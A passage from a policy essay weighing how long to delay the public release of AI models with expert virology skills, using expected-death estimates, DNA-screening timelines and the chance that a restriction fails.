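Screening is an exception because its timetable is short and known. Suppose a model that met Righetti's conditions were ready in December 2026. Delaying its public release by ten months would allow the US screening policy to take full effect first. Another year or two might give Congress enough time to extend screening to every supplier. A delay is much more useful if it lasts until a defence is ready than if it ends shortly before.

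Delay also helps even if no one uses the time to prepare. If Righetti's main scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, each month before AI gives people this capability avoids about 1,000 of them, worth roughly $8 billion by his valuation. When only a few hundred virologists need full access to a model, waiting could easily cost less than that.

### The case for longer restriction

Others conclude instead that restrictions should last as long as defences take to develop, so if protection against a new disease takes ten years, the restriction should last ten years too. Pilz and colleagues' worry that a better model may not produce a cure supports this argument, as does Anderljung and Hazell's view that limits on a capability are more likely to be warranted when later measures don't work well. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly want a lasting ban on publishing the weights of models with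 expert-level virology skills.

A long restriction can have value even if it fails before the defences are ready. The usual objection is that it probably would, which is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone. Even with the 20% yearly chance of failure assumed earlier, a ten-year restriction would last about four years on average. On Righetti's figures, four years without the added risk would avoid about 48,000 expected deaths, even if nobody used the time to prepare. The benefit would be much smaller if companies outside the agreement published equivalent models within months, as they have for other capabilities.

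The argument for longer restriction is therefore sound about the value of a long delay but weaker about whether anyone can achieve one. It also applies only to narrow limits, such as vetting access or filtering training data, because a broad restriction on AI in biology would slow work on vaccines and so prolong the need for the restriction.

Even a perfect restriction on AI would leave the risk from people who don't need AI to carry out an attack. Righetti estimates that risk at 2,000 expected deaths a year. Screening would reduce it too, and masks, clean air and vaccines would save lives in natural epidemics, which no limit on AI can prevent.
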